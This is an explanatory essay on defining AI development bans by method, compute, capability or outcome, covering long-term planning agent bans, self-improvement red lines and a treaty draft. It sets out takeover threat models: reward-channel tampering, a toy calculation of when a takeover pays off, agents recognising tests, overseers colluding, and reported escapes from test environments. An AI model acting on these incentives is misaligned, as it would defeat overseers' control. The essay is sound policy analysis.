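# Bans on AI development defined by architecture or training method, and how new methods outdate them

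## What a ban on AI development has to define

A method-based ban on AI development defines what it prohibits by how developers build a system, which can mean the model's structure, its training procedure, or the process by which one system helps produce the next. A capability-based ban depends instead on what the finished system can do. Both appear in proposals to stop AI that could escape human control or cause mass harm. Some of these proposals name a class of system, such as long-term planning agents, while several treaty drafts target the outcome, however developers reach it. Method-based bans can become outdated because engineers replace methods. If a different method gives the same result, the ban remains in force but does not cover the dangerous system.

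### How developers build a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They are deep neural networks. In his 2023 *Written Testimony* to a US Senate subcommittee, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described such a network as essentially a circuit with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. These numbers are called parameters, or weights. The architecture is how the network's parts connect and how information passes through them. Most language models use an architecture called the transformer, in which the computation for each word can draw directly on the words before it. Russell discussed the transformer in one footnote and told the senators that its details did not matter for his purposes.

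Training begins with pretraining. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A procedure then nudges the parameters so that the token that really came next would have scored a little higher, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The version of ChatGPT that Russell described had 175 billion parameters, learned from several hundred billion words, and predicted each word from the 3,000 before it. Developers track progress by the average surprise per token. For a text of N tokens this is

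L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it),

which they call the loss or log-perplexity; perplexity itself is e raised to the power L, and lower is better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most other techniques in modern AI merely harness the intelligence that this one simple process creates. He is OpenAI's chief scientist.

A pretrained model continues text and does little else reliably. To make ChatGPT, developers next trained the model on thousands of written conversations between pairs of paid people, one of them playing the machine. They then used reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries things, receives a score, and changes to score higher. In the version Russell described, people ranked possible answers, the system learned a measure of quality from the rankings, and training pushed the model towards answers that did well on it. Kaplan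 (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage now teaches models to solve science problems and write code as well as to be helpful and harmless. RL can produce large gains, as *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) shows by comparing two OpenAI models with roughly equal pretraining losses. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from RL. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near-doubling in the pace of improvement to April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to RL and to models that reason at length before answering. The timing doesn't prove that these methods caused the faster progress, though the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 supports that explanation.

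The trained model still only takes in text and returns text. To make an agent, a system that carries out many actions in sequence towards a goal, engineers wrap the model in a scaffold, which is ordinary software that supplies prompts, tools and memory and feeds each output back in as the next input. Auto-GPT, an early example, did this with GPT-4 without retraining it. In Russell's account, the resulting system could plan and carry out multi-step activities without waiting for a person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that recent improvements have come increasingly from techniques applied after pretraining and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier ones came largely from bigger models and more data. The capability that worries a legislature may therefore have come from any of several stages of development, and the relative importance of those stages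 has already shifted once.

A paradigm in AI is a combination of architecture and training method that researchers build on for years. Russell's history includes several: hand-written logic and planning from the 1960s, rule-based expert systems in the 1980s, statistical methods in the 1990s, then deep learning. Individual techniques span these periods. Arthur Samuel's draughts program, shown on television in 1956, already used reinforcement learning. AlphaGo, which beat the human world champion at Go in 2017, was a traditional tree-search program that used neural networks to choose which moves to explore and to judge positions. New methods have also disrupted legislation. While the EU was still working on its AI Act, large language models arrived, which nobody had considered at the drafting stage. The EU had to write a new section for them, and some member states proposed rewriting the Act's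 basic definition of AI.

### Method, resource, capability, developer

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) divides what a rule can target into how a system is made, what people use it for, and what it can do. He concedes that use is of little help with general-purpose systems, because they have no particular use. The practical choices for defining a ban on development are a method, a capability, an amount of some resource, or a developer.

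A rule that names a method has to define it. Schuett's example definition of reinforcement learning is "learning a policy from reward signals that maximizes a value function", where a policy is a rule for choosing actions and a value function measures the reward the system can expect. Recursive self-improvement can be classed as a capability in one text and a method in another. Schuett classes it as a capability, defined as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance", while other drafters treat it as a process in which developers use AI to build better AI.

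Governments have mostly chosen computation as the resource to measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the mechanism as a simple rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and regulates whoever exceeds it. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, and President Biden's executive order on AI used 10^26. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 set its threshold at $100 million of training cost. These thresholds trigger duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting, not bans, but a ban could use the same mechanism. Fixed thresholds become outdated in two ways. Training computation for frontier systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends such thresholds but acknowledges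 that better algorithms reach a given capability with less computation. A dangerous model can therefore fall below the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that every existing regime counts training computation and none attaches a duty to computation used when the model runs, which is the source of some recent gains.

A rule based on capability adjusts as the field advances. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for instance, counts a system as frontier if its performance on broad benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. This works for deciding whom to audit but not for a ban, which has to specify how much capability is too much. There is little agreement on that limit, and *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds that even "frontier AI" has no settled definition.

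The bluntest way to define a ban is to name the developers it covers, who then cannot avoid it by changing technique. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable. They observe that counting everything an AI company does would pass all their tests, but they reject this definition because it would also restrict safety research and outside access to the models. It would presumably also do nothing about a capable newcomer missing from the list of companies.

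### How a definition goes wrong

A legislature worried about autonomous agents might ban "transformers trained by reinforcement learning". In 2026, that definition would cover many of the agents the legislature is worried about.

A developer who wants the same agent need only drop one of the two elements. It can keep RL and change the architecture, or keep the transformer and train it to imitate recorded successes, perhaps those of a system already trained with RL. It can also leave an existing model unchanged and improve the scaffold. Lawyers call a definition under-inclusive when it leaves out cases that belong in it. Schuett judges every definition by technical approach to be under-inclusive, because the relevant risks do not come from any single approach. Adding detail makes the problem worse. If the drafters had written "reinforcement learning from human feedback", Anthropic could have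 argued that its constitutional AI method fell outside the definition. Russell explains that in this method the model ranks its possible outputs against written principles and so needs less human feedback.

The worry that limits push laboratories towards substitute methods has already come up in a related debate. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that laboratories agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and hold there until they can better understand and monitor their models. Perplexity reflects pretraining and, as Kaplan notes, does not depend on RL. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic replied that a limit on pretraining would give laboratories a reason to get more out of RL, which has alignment problems of its own. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that today's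 pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to yield a superhuman AI researcher. They still favour the limit, and nobody has tested their forecast.

The invented statute also forbids too much. It covers a transformer that learns to play board games by RL, and Schuett's own example of harmless work under a method-based definition is a game-playing agent of this kind. It also covers the safety training in which people rank a model's answers. Russell told the Senate that without this stage, ChatGPT would be prone to advise on suicide and to help with bioweapons. The stage makes such answers rarer, though it does not eliminate them, so a ban on it would outlaw one of the main tools for making the model refuse. Schuett's remedy for over-inclusion is to combine elements, as in a rule for facial recognition by police that relies on supervised learning (training on labelled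 examples). A combined definition covers fewer harmless cases, but it also gives developers one more condition they can deliberately avoid meeting, which makes the rule more likely to miss systems it should cover.

The terms in a definition also become less clear as methods change. Engineers alter transformers one part at a time, and the statute does not specify how many parts they can replace before the model is no longer a transformer. Schuett's definition of reinforcement learning mentions a value function, so a developer whose procedure scores whole answers and keeps no separate value function could argue that the definition does not cover it. Broader wording would last longer, but he points out that it would also be less precise.

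Numerical limits can become outdated too, including limits on perplexity. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives probability zero to any token containing one, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test text makes L infinite. The model would then fall on the permitted side of any limit, despite its capability. An auditor would spot that trick, but it would be harder to judge a company that begins to predict several tokens at once, fills in masked words instead of predicting the next one, or changes how it cuts text into tokens. Larsen and colleagues doubt that anyone could say clearly which of these changes counts as gaming. Differences in tokens already cause trouble without any gaming. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per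 word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token and would make its models look closer to a shared limit than they are.

### Why drafters favour methods anyway

Despite these faults, definitions based on method still appeal because the method can be checked early. A training run starts from a dataset, a request for chips, and code that sets out the architecture and objective, all of which exist before the model does. Schuett rates definitions by technical approach as precise, easy to understand, and practicable, since the developer has the necessary information. He also rates them as both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, and marks their ability to keep up with technical progress as "unknown".

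Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how routine checking might work. Each company would log every job on its chips, with the hours used, the person responsible and, for research jobs, the code and data. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs by whether they advance capabilities. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor would verify them. Dean and Larsen consider this basic version too weak for companies that intend to cheat, and estimate that further measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent. They also admit that they cannot define capabilities work precisely. Their scheme measures shares of computing, for which a 6 per cent error may be tolerable. A ban on any use of a particular method would need tighter checking, because 6 per cent of a large laboratory's chips is enough for a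 substantial training run.

Capabilities, by contrast, can be tested only once a model exists, and by then its weights can be stolen. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* favors a measurable input for this reason, and because tests for dangerous capabilities miss failures that nobody has thought of. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the evaluation group METR that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure, and Pachocki expects models to become more aware that they are being evaluated. Schuett rates capabilities well on precision, but he means capabilities such as physically moving objects, and he doubts that an adequate legal definition of general intelligence exists. Russell said in 2023 that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit only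 the systems posing an existential risk, or even how to define their precursors.

Drafters can define a ban by a feature that is visible in advance but may stop tracking the danger, or by the danger itself, which may not be visible until late. Westover and Sheffield's tests for a workable definition apply to bans as well as to their own scheme. Restricting the defined activity must slow progress, the definition must still work when companies relabel their work, and reasonable experts must mostly agree on how it applies. Westover and Sheffield would rather restrict harmless work than miss harmful work, which is easier to defend for a quota on computing than for a ban with penalties.

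People disagree about whether any description of a method can pass those tests for long. Those who would ban long-term planning agents think a well-chosen class of systems can remain closely linked to the danger. Drafters of outcome-based treaties doubt this and forbid the result instead, while others would keep methods out of the law altogether. Governments have regulated by technical description before, when they controlled encryption exports by key length.

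## The case for banning named methods and kinds of system

The fullest argument for banning a class of AI by name appeared in *Science* in April 2024. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed that governments stop developers from building long-term planning agents (LTPAs) above a certain level of capability, and strictly control the resources such agents require. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley, wrote the article with Russell, the legal scholars Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They argue that a capable LTPA would have an incentive to escape human control and that tests would probably not reveal this incentive.

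### Why an agent would gain from controlling its reward

A reinforcement learning agent chooses the actions that it expects to bring the most reward. In the article's example, the reward is money and the agent learns to maximise profit on an online shopping platform. The developer cannot put the goal itself into the agent. The agent receives a signal through a physical channel, such as a sensor, a server or a person at a keyboard, and has to work out from past signals which states of the world lead to high ones.

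Cohen had examined this problem in 2022 with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. Everything the agent has seen is consistent with reward depending either on the number on the box or on whatever number is in front of the camera. The agent can test this by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it up to the camera. If its reward rises to 1, it has learned that it can get more reward by controlling what the camera sees than by improving the world.

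The argument depends on several conditions, which Cohen listed in a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and must seek information whenever the benefits outweigh the downsides. It must not rule out in advance that tampering with the signal would bring high reward, and experimenting with its own inputs must not have extreme downsides. It must also have some way to take control. Cohen concludes that under these conditions, a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take over human infrastructure, set its reward to the maximum, and then work to reduce the chance of anyone interrupting. Using more energy can always lower that chance a little further, but never to zero, so he thinks human extinction is a likely side effect. He makes no claim about how likely developers are to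 build such an agent.

A toy calculation shows why the planning horizon matters. Suppose an agent earns an average reward of r per step by doing its job, out of a maximum of 1. It could instead spend k steps, earning nothing, on an attempt to seize the reward channel. The attempt succeeds with probability p and then brings a reward of 1 per step. If it fails, the operators shut the agent down and it earns nothing more. Over T steps the job is worth rT and the attempt is worth p(T − k). The attempt is therefore the better choice when p is greater than r and

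T > pk / (p − r).

With r = 0.8, p = 0.9 and k = 100, the agent does better by attempting a takeover if its horizon is longer than 900 steps, and by working honestly if it is shorter. An agent that would probably fail (p below r) has no reason to try, however far ahead it plans, and neither does a very capable agent that plans only a few steps ahead. This is roughly why the proposed ban combines a long horizon with a capability threshold.

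*Existential risks from AI?* (2024), a post on the blog Judgment Misguided, disputes the premise about reward. It argues that reinforcement learning in psychology does not require the learner to value reward, because a reward can just make the preceding response more likely, and that a system that sought reward for its own sake would do no better at its task and might do worse. The post's account of reinforcement fits many RL algorithms fairly well. The score determines the size and direction of each update to the neural network, and the finished network need not contain anything that represents the score. Cohen, however, expects an agent to perform better in a complicated world if it investigates with an open mind what brings reward. If he is right, training for high scores would tend to produce such agents. Neither he nor the blog offers an experiment that would decide the matter.

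The *Science* proposal depends on this dispute less than the post assumes. Cohen and his co-authors say that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and resist control. An agent that pursues profit itself over ten years, rather than a reward signal, still makes less profit if somebody switches it off.

### Why tests might not reveal the danger

Regulators usually deal with a dangerous product by testing it. The decisive test of whether an AI system would escape control is to give it the opportunity, but nobody can do that safely because the system might succeed. Testers can only stage an opportunity and hope that the system mistakes it for a real one. Cohen accepts that this would work for a while, but a system that recognises the test has good reason to behave well, because it will be released only if it passes. He imagines years of research and hundreds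 of papers showing that staged tests work on the most advanced agents of the day, and argues that these results would not apply to agents that can recognise a test. Also, in the toy calculation, an agent with a low chance of success works honestly because it expects to gain more that way, so its good behaviour does not predict what a more capable agent would do.

Cohen does not expect AI supervisors to solve the problem either. In scalable oversight, which he describes as the core direction of OpenAI's superalignment team, weaker agents give feedback to stronger ones, in enough steps that no overseer supervises a system far more powerful than itself. If all of them are reinforcement learners, he argues, an agent able to seize its own reward channel could also set every overseer's reward to the maximum, so it could always offer them more than people can. The collusion would only require one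 agent to act while the others did nothing.

Recent incidents partly support this pessimism about testing. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by leaders and published by the President of the Republic of Finland, states that capable systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) mentions announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken out of testing environments. The companies noticed, so tests can still reveal some of this behaviour, but an environment that fails to contain current models is poorly suited to testing more capable ones.

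### What the proposed ban would cover

The *Science* definition of an LTPA is "an algorithm designed to produce plans" that ranks plan A above plan B "when it expects that plan A is more conducive to a given goal" and does so "over a long time horizon". This describes a behaviour, specifically a rule for choosing between plans, and names no architecture or training method. A system might acquire that rule through RL, search, or a technique that nobody has invented yet.

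In the interview, Cohen spoke of stopping people from building systems "explicitly designed to be maximally competent at pursuing long-term goals". "Designed" refers to what the developer set out to make, so this wording could leave out a system that picked up long-range planning as a by-product of training for another purpose. RL agents are only the central example of LTPAs. A planner that has never received a reward can also be an LTPA, and an RL agent with a short horizon is not one.

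Cohen describes a "sufficiently capable" LTPA as one that could escape human control and take over human infrastructure. Testing for that directly is unworkable in his view, so the law would have to use proxies. He suggests that regulators list the dangerous capabilities that would indicate this ability, then estimate the resources and training regime an agent would need to reach it. One measure is training computation, which he calls crude. He would not commit to a figure. He mentioned 10 to the power of twenty-something operations, then said the exponent might be thirty-something, depending on the next few years.

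Developers could build what they liked below that limit, but above it they could not run algorithms capable of producing arbitrarily competent plans. Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, which brings training methods back into the law. He reasons that an imitator may need superhuman ability to predict exactly what a person would write, but that its output is only about as effective as the person's own text. He concedes that retraining the model towards another objective might bring out the hidden ability. An exempt model could therefore need little further work to become a prohibited one, and controls on resources would presumably have to cover large pretrained models as well as chips.

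The exemption also covers less than it once did. In 2024 Cohen called chatbots an "unholy hybrid", saying they were technically reinforcement learners but were strong because they imitated human text. Training has since shifted towards reinforcement learning, and few of the leading models of 2026 could be classed as pure imitators.

Cohen and colleagues propose enforcing the prohibition through mandatory reporting and controls on production. They want regulators to act before a system exists because they think nobody can safely test the finished one. To stop other countries from building such agents, Cohen would have the United States either restrict their access to the necessary resources or sign treaties and verify compliance. He wants governments to relax the rules as the science improves. He admits that the ban would cover harmless systems, and that some possible LTPAs would be "not only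 benign but magnificent". He would ban them anyway because he thinks nobody knows how to build an agent that could overpower its operators but would decline to.

### Bans on self-improvement

Other proposals name a process, the use of AI to improve AI. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). One of the red lines in their statement, which Bengio and Russell signed, was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This included creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so a model that builds its own successor would cross the line even if its own parameters stayed the same. Governments have not adopted this red line. States had still not agreed on any when Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for international red lines in September 2026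 (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

By then, AI researchers were treating self-improvement as a practical matter. In July, Fortune (2026) reported on a letter in which researchers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. One of their central concerns was how recursive self-improvement (RSI) interacts with misalignment, in which a system has goals its developers did not intend. A misaligned system that helps train its successor could pass on its faults, and a faster cycle would leave people less time to find them.

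Heads of state have been more cautious. The *Call for Control* of 21 September 2026 carries the names of 22 leaders and ministers, none of them from the United States or China. They asked for mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluation and common standards. They also suggested exploring an international institution that could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". They did not mention self-improvement or any training method.

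Brakel (2026) replied a week later in *We must pressure AI companies*, writing for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. He called the leaders' proposals excellent first steps, then asked countries to press companies to limit the use of RSI immediately, until research has made it safe. He also wanted more investment in hardware verification, to make a future agreement between China and the United States possible. Brakel attributed the request about RSI to Türk's open letter of 14 September. The UN's own news report on that letter, carried by Global Issues, instead highlighted incident reports, verification of AI capabilities and human rights checks. Brakel called for political pressure but gave no definition of RSI that a company could apply to its own work.

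Governments continued to favour evaluation at a meeting in November. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Canada, commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. The signatories include Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and LawZero, Bengio's research organisation. Bengio is not necessarily contradicting himself, since tests can be useful for present models even if they would fail for the agents that the *Science* article describes.

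The proposal closest to a statute is Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, says it would ban models that recursively improve themselves or independently change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. Both bans would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. The agency would license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory. Employees who disabled safeguards, logging or kill switches would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system.

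As of 29 September 2026, Khanna had not yet introduced the bill, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). The public details came from a summary he had given CNBC, so the legal definitions were not yet available.

Even in summary, the two prohibitions differ in how well they would last. A rule against a model changing its own shutdown controls protects those controls whether the model rewrites code, alters its parameters or uses another program to do the work. A rule against recursive self-improvement has to distinguish a model that improves itself from engineers who use a model to improve the next one, which is hard to do. The IDAIS statement would allow self-improvement with human approval and assistance, which an engineer at the laboratory might supply. Khanna would require a federal agency's consent, which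 a company could not so easily turn into a formality.

Representative Brad Sherman's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* also covers self-improvement. It would extend a statutory term to AI processes with any of several worrying features, and it lists "recursively self-improving AI", hacking and verifiable deception among the possible signs of ambition in a system. Sherman treats self-improvement as a symptom of a dangerous system, whereas Khanna would make it an offence in itself.

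Some researchers distrust the whole subject. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who wrote that the big AI companies were jumping on a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. The magazine also reports that Anthropic called for a pause days after confidentially filing to go public. Commercial motives are a good reason to check what companies say about their own models. They have less bearing on the *Science* article, which academics wrote two years earlier, or on Khanna's bill, which he says he based on talks with safety nonprofits, not on requests from AI executives.

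### Research without agents

A ban on planning agents would be much harder to defend if it ended AI research. Bengio's answer is a system that he calls Scientist AI, which he and a group of co-authors, Cohen among them, described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain the world without trying to change it. One component generates theories that could account for the data. Another answers questions by averaging over those theories, giving more weight to the ones that the data support:

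P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data),

where the sum runs over the theories. The output is a probability, and the system has no goal that one answer would serve better than another. A medical researcher could ask how likely a compound is to block a protein. An operator could also use the system to guard an ordinary agent, by asking how likely each proposed action is to cause harm and blocking those above a set level.

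The 2025 paper is a research plan, and the boundary it relies on is easy to cross. Someone could ask a Scientist AI which action would most probably increase a company's profits over ten years, carry out the answer, and ask again. A short scaffold could automate this loop. The combined system would produce plans and prefer those that serve a distant goal, so it would fit the definition of an LTPA even though nobody had retrained the model. A ban that exempted the model because of its training method would miss the combined system. The *Science* definition would cover it if regulators applied that definition to the whole system and not just the model.

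Cohen has proposed another alternative that keeps RL. In his Boxed Myopic AI, the agent works inside a sealed room with a human operator, and its reward depends only on the current episode. When the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens. The agent may understand how its advice will affect the world outside, but none of those effects can change its reward. In the toy calculation, T is too short for a takeover to increase the agent's reward. Cohen thinks developers could build this, but admits that such an agent could not interact with the economy at high frequency, which would be inconvenient for some applications. Without a law, companies that sell agents to work continuously for customers would have little reason to choose it.

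### Whether the category is too vague

Schuett's criticism of technical definitions, that the danger does not come from any single approach, seems to apply to a ban on LTPAs too. A company could stop using RL and call its next agent a search tool or an assistant. Supporters of the ban can reply that the hazard comes from pursuing a goal over a long horizon, whatever the algorithm is called. The argument about incentives applies to any capable system that chooses between plans by how well they serve a distant goal, whatever its architecture or training method. If a substitute for RL produces such a system, the developer has still built an LTPA, so on paper the definition is far more durable than one that names transformers or RL.

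The term "long time horizon" is still vague, and any fixed number would become outdated. In the toy calculation, the dangerous horizon began at 900 steps. A better agent that needed only 50 steps for its attempt and succeeded 95 per cent of the time would gain from a takeover over any horizon longer than about 317 steps. A statute that drew the line at 900 steps would then permit agents that stood to gain from a takeover, so the limit would have to fall as agents became more capable.

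Enforcement is a more serious problem. An inspector can read the rule for choosing plans in the code of a hand-written planning program, but in a neural network that rule is spread across billions of parameters, where nobody can reliably read it. The inspector would have to infer the rule from behaviour, which Cohen says is an untrustworthy guide in exactly the systems that matter. Regulators would then have to rely on the proxies, training computation and training regime, and both can become outdated in the same ways that other technical limits already do.

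In the position paper *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025), Osogami accepts the danger of long-term planning agents but proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. This measure does not depend on the model's training method. But a regulator can observe it only when the agent runs, and a company might shorten its sequences on paper by having an employee approve every tenth step without reading it.

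Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that he was not optimistic about drawing an extremely tight boundary around the dangerous agents, and that "we can't afford to wait until we are able to". His case therefore depends on which mistake would be worse. A ban that is too broad would deprive people of useful agents until a legislature corrected it, whereas a ban that missed a system able to take control might leave nobody able to correct anything. For people who accept his argument about incentives, that difference is enough to justify a loose definition. People who doubt that trained systems would pursue reward or distant goals in this way have much less reason to give up useful agents, particularly now that long-running agents are among the industry's main products.

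## The case for banning the outcome by any method

Some drafters would forbid the dangerous result, however a developer reaches it, instead of choosing a class of system to ban. They would also list and restrict every method they know of that could produce it, because officials need something to check before the result exists. The general prohibition would still apply to a developer who found a method missing from the list.

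The most detailed text of this kind is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, would lead to human extinction if anyone built it with techniques like today's. The drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law and that many of their numbers are guesses, so it makes sense to read the draft as a worked example of how to write such a ban.

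### The general ban in the treaty draft

Article I commits each country not to develop or deploy ASI, or seek to, "by any means". Countries must also prevent activities that "materially advance toward ASI", because nobody is certain when further progress would produce it.

Article II defines ASI as any AI so superhuman in its thinking that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". AI means a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action. Neither definition mentions neural networks, so a program written entirely by hand could count as ASI if it were capable enough.

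Proving that a laboratory was aiming at ASI would be hard, but Article II makes such proof mostly unnecessary. If a developer exceeds the treaty's limits without authorisation from a new International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), the treaty presumes that it is trying to create ASI. A company could not excuse an oversized training run by saying it only wanted a better customer service assistant. Because Article XII allows countries, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb the hardware of a state that is aiming at ASI, a breach of a technical limit could become grounds for using force.

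### What the definitions catch and miss

Article II defines a training run as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters, using "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Gradient-based methods calculate how a small change to each parameter would affect the score, and nearly all current models learn this way. Evolutionary training makes many randomly altered copies of a network and keeps those that perform best. This needs no gradients, but it counts as a training run because it searches for better parameters. The definition also lists reinforcement learning, pretraining, fine-tuning and self-play as examples. A developer could escape the invented statute against "transformers trained by reinforcement learning" by replacing either the transformer or the reinforcement learning, but could escape this definition only with a method that doesn't optimise parameters.

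Some replacements for neural networks would fall outside the treaty's limits on training computation. Article II describes parameters as specifications of how information moves through a neural network. A company that built a powerful system out of millions of logical rules or lines of ordinary code would have optimised no parameters in this sense, so it would have carried out no training run and the limits would not apply. The drafters know that their terms belong to a particular period, and they note that the development of AlphaGo does not fit neatly into the modern division between pretraining, post-training and inference (running the finished model).

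A second gap matters more at present. The draft's research restrictions depend on another defined term, "methods used to create frontier models". This includes architectures, training algorithms, data and ways of cutting text into tokens, and Article II adds that new methods may appear. However, the definition excludes methods that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting, so most work on scaffolds would be exempt. A laboratory could take a model it trained before the treaty, give it a long-term memory, run a thousand copies that check one another's work, and use far more computation on each answer. The combined system might be much more capable, yet the laboratory would have conducted no training run and changed no restricted method.

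Without the exemption, the treaty could end up regulating how people word their requests to a chatbot. The exemption also carries more risk now than in 2025, because the existing models that developers could build on are stronger. Article I would still forbid the combined system if it was ASI or a material step towards it, but inspectors would have no specific rule to apply while the laboratory was assembling it.

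Article VIII deals with the gap for systems outside neural networks by restricting research into "paradigms beyond machine learning". This clause would cover the company with millions of logical rules. It might also cover neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit logic, and some brain-inspired designs, depending on how the agency interpreted it.

This clause is broader than the one on machine learning. An improvement to a frontier method counts as Restricted Research only if it would make models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. Research into other paradigms counts whether or not it improves anything, so someone working on a new kind of timetable planner that involves no learning could be doing Restricted Research. The agency must classify all Restricted Research as either Controlled, which governments monitor, or Banned, which nobody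 may fund, publish or teach. Unless the agency narrowed the category, the timetable researcher would at least be monitored.

As a fallback for methods that nobody thought to name, this draft and MIRI's later agreement both prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Chip controls make these limits enforceable, because any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, would have to be in a facility that the agency monitors. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so a hidden cluster of that size would need two years at full speed to reach 10^24.

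At monitored facilities, Article VII also guards against unfamiliar methods by requiring operators to switch off chips unless inspectors can establish that the chips are not doing anything prohibited. A developer would therefore gain nothing by running a computation too novel for inspectors to recognise. This is a stronger protection than any definition, but it works only against methods that need a lot of chips.

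### Who keeps the lists current

Definitions in a statute stay fixed until a legislature changes them, whereas the treaty draft would let the agency change its definitions. If waiting would pose a security risk, the agency's Director-General could immediately change the computation limits or the boundary of Restricted Research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the 15-country Executive Council approved it. The Council would first seek consensus, but after 24 hours a majority could decide. Amending the treaty's articles would be far harder, because a single country could block it.

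This procedure could close a gap within days of somebody noticing it. Under Article IX, the agency might notice one through interviews with researchers, auditors inside high-risk organisations, and monitoring of where former AI researchers live and work. The drafters cite a 2025 interview in which David Luan, the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a giant computing budget to develop a frontier model. An agency could keep track of a group that small, but its members are experts in the current paradigm, and the person who invents the next one may not be among them.

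AI also now does some of the research. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, read MPs a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute, which Byrne (2026) reproduces in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute wrote that AI companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence that this is speeding up development. If software can do much of the researchers' work, tracking them reveals less about what they are working on.

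Restricting publication would also raise legal problems, at least in the United States. The drafters compare their rules with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made some nuclear information secret. In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb but dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such secrecy violates the right to free speech. A ban on publishing AI algorithms would raise that question again.

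### MIRI's later agreement

In November 2025 MIRI's governance team published a revised proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It defines ASI as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and omits the earlier draft's reference to destroying humanity.

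They also describe narrower restrictions on research that advances towards ASI or would undermine the agreement, for instance by making it harder to verify. These would cover a paradigm outside machine learning only if it seemed likely to lead to ASI or interfere with enforcement, so the timetable researcher could carry on without supervision. But officials would have to judge a new paradigm's prospects while it was still weak. In the 1990s, when statistical methods were ahead, an official applying this test would probably have left neural networks unrestricted.

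The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues needs its research restrictions because better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on computation. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then after three years a fixed limit would allow models that had once needed 27 times as much computation. In 2025 they believed the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. They warned that advances in capabilities or development methods could make it less effective, and both have advanced for another year since then.

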